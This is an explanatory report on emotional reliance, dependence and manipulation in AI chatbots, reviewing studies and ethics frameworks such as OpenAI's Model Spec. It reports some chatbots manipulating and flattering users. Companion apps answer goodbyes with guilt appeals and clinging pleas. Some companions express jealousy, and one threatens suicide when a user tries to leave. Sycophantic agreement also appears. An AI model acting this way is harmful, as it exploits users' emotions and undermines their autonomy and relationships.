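# Emotional reliance, dependence and manipulation of users in AI ethics and safety frameworks

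## What emotional reliance, dependence and manipulation mean

Emotional reliance on AI means turning to a chatbot for emotional support or for help managing one's feelings. People have done this for about as long as chatbots have existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the program ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. Shevlin, in *All too human?*, an overview of AI systems for companionship and romance, notes that many students found the very simple program easy to talk to and even shared quite personal information with it.

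The script that made ELIZA famous imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly encourages the patient to keep talking. One rule turned any statement of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X". Weizenbaum wrote that such replies let the speaker "maintain his sense of being heard and understood", in a passage that Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes. In the sample conversation he published, a young woman tells the program that it is like her father in some ways. A psychoanalyst would see transference in this remark, meaning that she is carrying over feelings from an earlier relationship.

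People's reactions to ELIZA alarmed its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) traces the best-known story through his writings. His secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he was writing that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He also recalled that many psychiatrists urged him to develop ELIZA for clinical use. The tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has is now called the ELIZA effect.

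The story is weak evidence because it is one man's anecdote, and Berry and Ciston found that the sample conversation changed between the archive and the published versions and may combine several users. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) also argue that the program was a sophisticated platform, not just the pattern-matching therapist people remember. The secretary's request for privacy does suggest that someone can confide in a machine while knowing that it is one. Wanting privacy is not a delusion, since people also shut the door to write a diary.

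### Chatbots with memory and a voice

ELIZA's scripted patterns made its limits easy to spot. Today's chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can sustain a long, open-ended conversation and adapt to earlier conversations with the user. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers and companion chatbots, describes the result as "a responsive present, a shared past" and a recognisable social other, none of which requires the AI to have human feelings.

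A companion chatbot is one that a company builds, or a person uses, for an ongoing personal relationship. Replika and Character.AI were built for this purpose, while ChatGPT is a general assistant that some people use as a companion. Recent US surveys cited by Nguyen and colleagues found that 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship, and that 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers used them for emotional support or advice.

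Voice makes users feel even closer to a chatbot. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a voice mode for ChatGPT that sighed and paused to take breaths. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, outside testers thanked the chatbot more often than before and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended, and this prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being.

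OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the August 2024 safety document for the underlying model, already contains a section on "Anthropomorphization and emotional reliance" (anthropomorphization means attributing human qualities to nonhuman things). One tester told the model, "This is our last day together." Such remarks seemed benign to OpenAI, but it wanted to know how their effects might develop over longer periods. It also warned that a model that stores and recalls details about its user could lead to "over-reliance and dependence". OpenAI scored GPT-4o on four risks that could affect its release, including persuasion, but left emotional reliance unscored and discussed it separately as a possible effect on society.

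### Reliance, attachment and overreliance

Nguyen and colleagues use "emotional reliance" as a neutral term for the extent to which a person turns to an AI for emotional support and regulation. Someone who comes home from a bad shift and types out the day's grievances to a chatbot until they can sleep is relying on it emotionally, and may not be harmed by it. Nguyen and colleagues call this emotional overreliance when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. The worker has reached that point when they can't end any evening without the chat, no longer tell friends about the job at all, and wait for the chatbot's opinion before deciding whether to resign.

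Nguyen and colleagues define emotional overreliance by qualities such as "exclusive" and "compulsive" rather than by amount. With factual tasks, overreliance is fairly clear because it means accepting a wrong answer from an AI, but comfort has no wrong answer of that kind. A limit on amount would require someone to decide how much emotional support from a machine is too much, which they decline to do. The drawback is that "exclusive" and "compulsive" describe a pattern over weeks, which nobody can identify from a single message.

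Relational harm is a bad consequence that arises in or through a relationship with an AI. For example, a husband may feel shut out because his wife now takes every worry to her chatbot. The user can also be harmed, by becoming distressed or isolated. Nguyen and colleagues designed their taxonomy to distinguish these harms from overreliance, which can occur without them.

Attachment, by contrast, is a bond with one particular figure whose absence hurts and whom no substitute can replace. A user who misses the old chatbot after an update changes its manner is attached to it. The bond may be partly make-believe. Shevlin distinguishes ironic anthropomorphism, in which people treat a chatbot as a person much as they would a character in a story, from the sincere kind. He thinks a user who truly believes the chatbot returns their affection may be at greater risk of putting it before human friends.

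Frequent use, affection and dependence can therefore occur separately. A student who practises Spanish with a chatbot every hour may feel nothing for it. A widower may say good night to his AI companion with real warmth and still go to choir practice on Thursdays. A manager with no fondness for a chatbot may be unable to face a difficult phone call without its reassurance. Of the three, only the manager shows signs of dependence. Habit is also a weak indicator of dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a controlled study in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion at a four-week follow-up. However, people assigned to use a chatbot may differ from those who seek one out.

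OpenAI instead uses "emotional reliance" to mean concerning patterns of use. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of an exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations, and calls harmless use "healthy engagement". The corresponding test in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* covers "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) keeps this usage and lists emotional reliance with self-harm and eating disorders among the areas where users under 18 get stricter safeguards.

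The choice of term affects how large the problem appears. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that around 0.15% of its weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The surveys found that one American adult in ten sought emotional support or advice from chatbots. Both figures could be described as "emotional reliance", but they measure different behaviour in different populations. From here on, this report uses "emotional reliance" only in the neutral sense and calls the unhealthy kind "emotional overreliance" or "emotional dependence", even where OpenAI's own documents say "reliance".

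### Manipulation, persuasion and sycophancy

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Its everyday examples include guilt trips, peer pressure, and emotional blackmail, where one person threatens to sulk or withdraw friendship unless the other gives way.

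One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence. This definition fits subliminal advertising but applies poorly to guilt trips, because the target almost always notices them. The same problem arises with chatbots. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people's relationships with AI companions, describes a participant whose companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. The pressure was not hidden, and other participants in the same position felt responsible for their companion's emotional well-being.

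Manipulation is influence that exploits emotional or cognitive weaknesses instead of giving reasons, and it need not be secret. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts it with persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates. For example, a chatbot that recommends going to bed early because the user has an exam tomorrow is using persuasion, but one that responds to "good night" by pleading not to be left alone is manipulating the user, whether or not the user stays.

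*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses slightly different definitions. It treats persuasion as the general term for changing beliefs or behaviour, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. It distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how options are presented. It classes deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

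They also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, which disrespects the person's capacity to decide. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person. A guilt trip that the user laughs off causes only process harm. Their definition requires "deliberately" circumventing someone's reasoning, which is hard to establish for a machine. Their experiments largely avoid this problem by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages and separately measuring whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

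Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, narrows this to inappropriate agreement, since a model ought to agree with a user who is right. It is fine for a model to comfort someone whose dog has died, but sycophantic to tell a man that he is right to cut off his sister over a forgotten birthday.

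Training may be part of the explanation. People choose which of a model's answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as effective, but warns that optimizing too heavily for human approval can make models sycophantic or deceptive.

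The extent to which raters are to blame is less clear than it once seemed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons and found that raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result in all three. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Raters were divided on moral and interpersonal claims that called for correction. For these claims, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, an open website where users vote between answers, but slightly negative in Community Alignment, a collection with annotators from five countries. What a model learns about responding to such claims may therefore depend on which raters the developer uses.

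Personal information supplied after training also increases inappropriate agreement. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised it by about 7 percentage points. Features that give a chatbot a shared history with its user may therefore also make it more likely to agree when it should not.

A user can become dependent on a chatbot without being manipulated. A lonely person may come to need it every night simply because it is always there, even if it is honest and kind in every reply and never asks them to stay. Nguyen and colleagues make the related point about safety tests that a supportive answer can be appropriate in itself while many such answers together reinforce a withdrawal from other people. Users can also be manipulated without any prior bond. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises an audit in which five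 of six major companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt appeals, which significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population. Banning guilt appeals would therefore not help the lonely user, and most people in that sample would not be covered by a rule that protects only dependent users.

### Four kinds of framework

Governments, companies and expert bodies address these problems in four kinds of document, which differ greatly in how binding they are. Ethics guidelines are not binding. For example, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a guide to generative AI for its member states that offers shared principles and aims to bring national policies closer together, but companies are not required to follow it.

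A behaviour specification is a developer's published statement of how its model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. It guides the company's training and testing, but the company can rewrite it and the model may depart from it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* includes a commitment that bears directly on dependence. The company intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", though OpenAI itself judges which time on the site is beneficial.

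Frontier safety frameworks are developers' policies for finding and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Developers promise to add safeguards to a model, or hold it back, if tests show that it has a dangerous capability. The frameworks mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, though a few companies include manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these frameworks as voluntary and notes that no standardised external audits exist for them. However, California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting.

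Whether a law defines manipulation by its process or its outcome affects what the law prohibits. Akbulut and colleagues read Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act as prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". A chatbot's plea that keeps someone awake for an extra half hour is manipulation by most of the definitions above, but would probably remain legal under that article.

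## How chatbots encourage dependence and what it does to users

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people usually start getting emotional support from AI by accident, while using it for something else. For example, someone asks ChatGPT to soften a tense email, complains about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a sympathetic reply. The next complaint comes more easily. Over the following weeks, the user confides more in a chatbot that is always available, sounds like a person, mostly agrees, and remembers what it was told. Eventually the user may turn to it out of habit and to friends less often. Both the product and the user contribute at every stage, but the evidence is much better for some stages than for others.

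### An accidental start

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before an experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. They mostly used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT (68%), and rarely used products built for companionship (5%).

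Stated intentions are also a poor guide to how people relate to chatbots on Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users of the site in the United States. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, yet 51% described the relationship in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Some of them may have been describing a role-play, such as a love story, rather than their own feelings.

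At this stage, people turn to a chatbot because it answers at once, at any hour, without seeming tired or annoyed, and because they have a need that nobody else is meeting just then, such as wanting to talk at two in the morning after a quarrel. Some users also have fewer people to ask. In the Character.AI survey, people with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more to the chatbots. None of the trials described below varied the hours at which a chatbot was available, so the case that availability matters rests on argument and users' own accounts.

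The main evidence that people can become dependent on chatbots by accident comes from a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). Researchers asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. At the start and end of the trial, participants also said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues.

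Shi and colleagues report that among people given personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among people given non-personal topics. Because the topic conditions were assigned at random, this is good evidence that discussing personal matters with an AI makes people more willing to do so again, or at least to say they would.

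The trial is weaker evidence that people stumble into dependence, because participants with personal topics were given a prompt every day and had not drifted into those conversations. Preferences also barely changed among people who kept to subjects such as history and technology, which suggests that routine use shifts preferences only once it turns personal. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which draws on the same trial, found that preferences shift even when people have not chosen AI support. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, gives some support to the idea that people become dependent by accident. It found emotional effects of chatbot use in a group where very few people used chatbots for companionship, though it relied on self-reports.

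### Human-like cues

A chatbot that jokes, claims feelings or talks about its own past encourages people to treat it as company. Kirk and colleagues varied the strength of this behaviour in Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings researchers can alter. They trained a "steering vector" *v*, a direction in the model's internal activity that makes it seek a relationship with the user, and changed the model's normal internal state *h* to *h* + λ*v*. The model seeks a relationship least at λ = −1, behaves normally at 0 and seeks one most at +1. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 participants to one of five values of λ for four weeks of short weekday conversations.

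The relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment than the cold ones. On 100-point scales, participants' sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher, and their sense of being understood about 10 points higher. Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking, around λ = 0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their model at λ = 0.28, closer to that peak than to zero.

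In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, that advantage had shrunk to 4 points, but sadness at parting had grown over the same month. Psychologists who study addiction call this divergence between enjoyment and attachment a separation of "liking" from "wanting".

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. That figure is hard to interpret because sorting people by two noisy trends will put some in every group by chance. The comparison between randomised groups is more reliable. About 4 more people in every 100 showed the pattern when they talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one. When the conversations were also about emotional matters, the difference was about 9 in 100.

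Users also bring their own expectations to chatbots. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk once a week to a generic chatbot. By the third week, participants had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. The chatbot was deliberately plain, so much of the resemblance probably came from the users.

The same human-like cues can have little effect on other people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared participants assigned to chat with a companion for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days with others assigned to play word games. The two groups did not differ overall in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. Chatbot users who saw the chatbot as more human reported a larger effect on their dealings with other people, but this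 is a correlation, because the researchers could not assign anyone to see it that way.

### Confiding, agreement and memory

Talking about feelings makes people disclose more. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional topics or British politics with an AI. The emotional group was about 4 points more comfortable sharing personal information in the first week, and about 9 points more comfortable by the fourth. This group also reported relying on the AI more, for example by wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions.

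It is less clear that confiding in chatbots leads people to use them more. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. In this group, heavy use seems to have come before disclosure. Intensive users at the start disclosed more a year later, but people who disclosed a lot at the start did not go on to use chatbots more intensively.

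Confiding in a chatbot can also become distressing. *From Reliance to Overreliance* records 25 cases in which emotional dependence and relational harm occurred together. One participant felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. Dependence may have caused some of this distress, but the participant could equally have been alone already and only just noticed it.

The agreement stage has the best experimental evidence. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Some discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions, and the rest had no chatbot. The three chatbots used the same model and tone instructions, and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

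People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social life than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points among those who used the sycophantic one. The researchers' analysis suggests that the smaller gap explains part of the lower satisfaction.

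In another of their experiments, with 592 people, those who had a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot then expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. Both effects were small. The three-week trial also used dilemmas in which the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as refusing to help someone. Uncritical support is most likely to do harm in such cases, so the effect may well be smaller when a chatbot flatters someone about their holiday plans.

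Users' own choices also play a part. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Memory seems to matter to users, but it played a smaller role in trials. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, one young woman said she felt her companion cared when he suddenly brought up a small detail she had mentioned days before. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it had little effect on their attachment and none on their health. Relationship-seeking models gave an impression of personal knowledge even without a memory. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people also felt increasingly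 understood by a chatbot that started afresh each time.

A month is a short time to build a shared history, and a companion that can recall several years may have effects that no trial has yet captured. Memory may also affect users indirectly, since models agree more when they are given a profile of the user.

### Pressure to stay

Companies that sell subscriptions or advertising benefit when people stay longer, and they can tell from a goodbye when someone is about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it could exceed half among conversations with many messages.

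They then tested six popular companion apps: PolyBuzz, Character.AI, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user in the 1,200 farewells, although the paper describes them as real. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then sent a farewell, and the researchers classified the app's reply. In 37% of cases the reply used one of six emotional tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, others hinted at something the user would miss, and others described physically holding the user back. The 37% figure comes from very short chats with a simulated new user, so it doesn't measure how often the apps use these tactics on long-term users.

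De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 US adults, controlling how the chatbot replied to a goodbye. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that users stayed longer, sent more messages and wrote more words. The multiple is so large partly because most people do very little after saying goodbye.

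The tactics worked by provoking curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Some participants stayed to find out what the chatbot had been about to tell them, and others stayed to object. The tactics also made people more likely to feel manipulated, to intend to leave the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. These experiments are strong causal evidence that a plea can delay someone's departure, but they did not test whether repeated pleas make anyone dependent. Staying to object is also not a sign of attachment to the chatbot.

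*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* is the best source on what happens inside a long relationship, though it is smaller and less controlled. It draws on interviews with 16 people from seven countries who began a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. When one man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. When a woman feared ending up alone with her cats, her companion told her "you have me". After another woman's parents opposed a trip to a concert, her companion promised to stay by her even if other people did not understand her.

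Some companion chatbots sent messages that expressed jealousy or pressured users not to end the relationship. One woman who travelled to see her boyfriend received notifications that read, "why are you with a person and not me right now?" When another woman tried to break up with a companion that had criticised her clothes and called her an idiot, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a real person, but she was still scared, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

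The study treats such behaviour as a kind of deceptive design that exploits people's urge to look after a relationship, but interviews and chat excerpts cannot establish that a company intended it. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a figure from a book who has a mental illness. Several participants had relationships with general assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek). A model trained on many love stories might act like a jealous lover without being instructed to retain customers, although the company still decides whether to let this continue. The study also cannot show how common any of this is, since it had 16 volunteers and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted about their experiences.

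### Less time with other people

The last stage is displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people. Fang and colleagues found that participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over their four-week trial. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT. The researchers mention holidays and the season as possible explanations.

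When the analysis adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. But being assigned a voice also made people talk for longer, so adjusting for time makes it harder to tell whether voice caused the difference. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but they were less dependent on the chatbot, contrary to the expectation that intimate conversation increases dependence.

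The trial's most quoted finding is that heavy users were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and more problematic use. This is a correlation, because the researchers asked for at least five minutes of use a day and participants decided whether to go beyond that. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28. Lonely people may have had more time, or more reason, to keep talking. Most participants finished the month about as lonely as they had started.

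In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned participants to stop for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the services in their browsers. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the 14-day group, a small difference. This group also saw other people in person more often and felt better supported. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely than the one-day group. Their mood and wider well-being did not measurably improve.

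This is the clearest causal evidence that using AI can increase loneliness, but it is not about emotional reliance. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants described asking a relative for a recipe, or a colleague for ideas, when they would normally have asked the chatbot. Using AI can apparently reduce people's contact with others even if they don't confide in it.

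The size of the effect calls for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who abstained for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, while the others could earn less than $6. This may help explain why 86% of the abstaining group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the comparison group. The trial also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably removed the most dependent users.

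The evidence on whether companion chatbots displace time with other people is observational. In the year-long follow-up of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that people who kept up intensive or confiding use had slightly lower well-being at the end, and that less in-person time with others accounted for most of the link. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so the data can't distinguish users whose chatbot use reduced their time with friends from those who lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to a chatbot. Only 37% of the original group returned for the second survey, and most of the dropout was due to people leaving the recruitment platform.

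### Lonely people and lonely users

Lonely people probably seek out chatbots, and chatbots probably make some people lonelier. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more for social purposes, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, isolation and chatbot use each appeared to increase the other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that increased use was associated with greater isolation four months later.

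The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse, since it appeared on both measures. The reverse depends on one survey item, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. Knowing which change came first helps establish the direction of the effect but does not settle it. A divorce, for instance, could increase someone's chatbot use in March and their isolation in July without the chatbot causing the isolation.

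The type of use also matters. In a 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, more intensive chatbot use was associated with higher well-being, but using chatbots mainly for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially among people who disclosed a lot. Studies that record only hours of use could easily miss this difference, or find no association because the two patterns cancel out.

Some trials do find benefits, but their results depend heavily on what the chatbot is compared with. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by a team that also included De Freitas, found that a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than the other activities it tested. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one session with a chatbot that helps people reconsider their beliefs about a break-up led to a lasting reduction in distress.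 Its comparison group only filled in questionnaires, so part of the benefit might have come from putting the break-up into words.

Studies with stronger comparisons find less benefit from chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science describes a trial in which university students interacted with a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student, or kept a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. This appears to contradict the finding that AI companions match human company. One possible explanation is that a chatbot gives immediate relief that does not accumulate. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking models improved people's mood after a conversation but did not improve their emotional or social health after a month.

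Studies of older adults are too few to show whether conversational agents affect loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a review that pooled three trials with 190 participants, found no significant effect. Its estimate was consistent with anything from a very large benefit to a substantial harm.

Using AI for a kind of emotional support can also encourage human contact rather than displace it. In another experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, half the participants used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation with someone they knew, while the other half used it for something unrelated. Those who had practised were more likely to have the conversation.

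*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, finds stronger evidence for short-term symptom relief from structured therapeutic chatbots than it does for companion chatbots. According to the review, researchers have documented dependence and displacement in some groups of users, but nobody has yet measured them as causal effects across a whole population.

### When access ends

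A company can end a user's relationship with a chatbot by removing a feature, replacing the model or closing down. De Freitas and colleagues recount that users reported reactions resembling grief when Replika removed erotic role-play from its app.

People lose different things in such endings. The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, and its users could at best try to recreate their companions on another service. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. ChatGPT kept working, but some users felt that a familiar personality had gone. After they protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

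*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) applies to such endings the idea of ambiguous loss, the loss of someone who is neither fully present nor fully gone, as families of people with dementia experience. The idea fits an altered Replika or a replaced GPT-4o better than it fits Soulmate, which disappeared entirely. Protests by users show that the distress can be real, but not how common it is, because users who weren't upset had little reason to post.

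The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers a rough measure of dependence in the general population. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. They had reported far more sadness at parting than those who skipped the goodbye. People who had talked to the AI for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had talked to it once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to these groups. Sadness rose most in the final week, when daily access was about to end. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with between 2% and 3.5% for the other versions.

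Losing access to a chatbot does not always hurt users. Going without ChatGPT for two weeks made participants in Zhao and colleagues' study less lonely. But they had agreed to the break, knew when it would end and mostly missed a tool for getting things done. Soulmate users in 2023, by contrast, permanently lost a companion because of someone else's decision.

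## What ethics guidelines and company rules say about reliance

Official guidance on emotional attachment to AI is older than ChatGPT. In July 2020 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a questionnaire developers can use to check their own products. One question is whether a system might create human attachment, stimulate addictive behaviour or manipulate its users. Developers who think it might should then consider what they have done to limit addiction and to help people who form a "disproportionate attachment".

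The group did not explain what the attachment should be proportionate to. The maker of a companion app could argue that its users' attachment is proportionate to the comfort they get from the app. Because the list is voluntary, nobody is required to review that answer.

Other general guidelines are about as brief. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary profile of generative AI risks in July 2024. It lists "emotional entanglement" under "Human-AI Configuration", alongside over-reliance and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily), but does not define entanglement. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021, urges governments to develop guidelines on how robots affect relationships between people, with special attention to mental and physical health, and to support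 research on long-term use by children and young people. It calls for particular care with some products, including chatbots and companion robots.

In 2024, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 7014, a standard for engineers. It sets out ethical practices for designing systems that can "identify, quantify, respond to, or simulate affective states" (emotions and similar conditions). People can also come to depend on a chatbot with an impersonal manner, so emulated empathy is only part of the problem.

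A developer could follow all four documents and still not know what its chatbot should write to someone who wants to log off.

### Conditions for an appropriate relationship

In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, a group that included philosophers at Google DeepMind, examined what makes a relationship between a person and an AI assistant appropriate. They began with four values found in good relationships between people: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care.

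From these they derived four ways in which a relationship with an assistant can go wrong. It can harm the user directly, emotionally or physically. It can limit the user's personal development, as it might for a shy student who uses a chatbot to rehearse every conversation but never has one with a person. It can exploit the user's emotional dependence. And it can leave people dependent on a product whose maker isn't adequately committed to their needs, which is roughly what happened to Soulmate's users when it closed.

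Avoiding all four can serve as a minimum condition for an appropriate relationship, even when the user enjoys the relationship. On this view, dependence is not wrong in itself. A widower who needs his nightly chat has no grounds for complaint unless someone exploits that need, for example by raising the price in the week of his wife's anniversary. But a chatbot cannot promise to be there next year, so the company has to make that commitment.

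Flourishing is the hardest condition to apply because people disagree about how much company a person needs to flourish. A developer with hundreds of millions of users has many who hold different views on this.

### OpenAI's rule on real-world ties

In the mid-2025 essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang of OpenAI wrote that she expected people to form real emotional connections with ChatGPT. She promised that the company would reflect its research on this in the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave.

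In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its *Model Spec* (2025). The section forbids the model any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The model should support the user's connection to the wider world, even if the user sees it as a companion, and help people reach their own decisions. It must not be the first to escalate emotional closeness, for instance by flirting. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe further updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but neither entry mentions a change to this section.

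OpenAI uses pairs of good and bad replies to show what it allows. In one example, a user thinks they are developing romantic feelings for the model and asks if that is okay. In the good reply, the model warmly tells them it is, provided the feelings don't damage their real-life relationships or make them withdraw from what matters. In the bad reply, it claims a special connection and tells the user not to worry about "the others". When another user wants to stop talking to all their friends, the model's good reply suggests that they tell their friends how they feel.

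In one of OpenAI's examples, a user feels a little lonely one night. The good reply offers to listen and asks what would help most, without telling the user to phone a friend. The bad reply says the model wishes it could hold the user. OpenAI therefore accepts emotional reliance in the neutral sense, and objects only when the model competes with other people or expresses wishes like the one in the bad reply.

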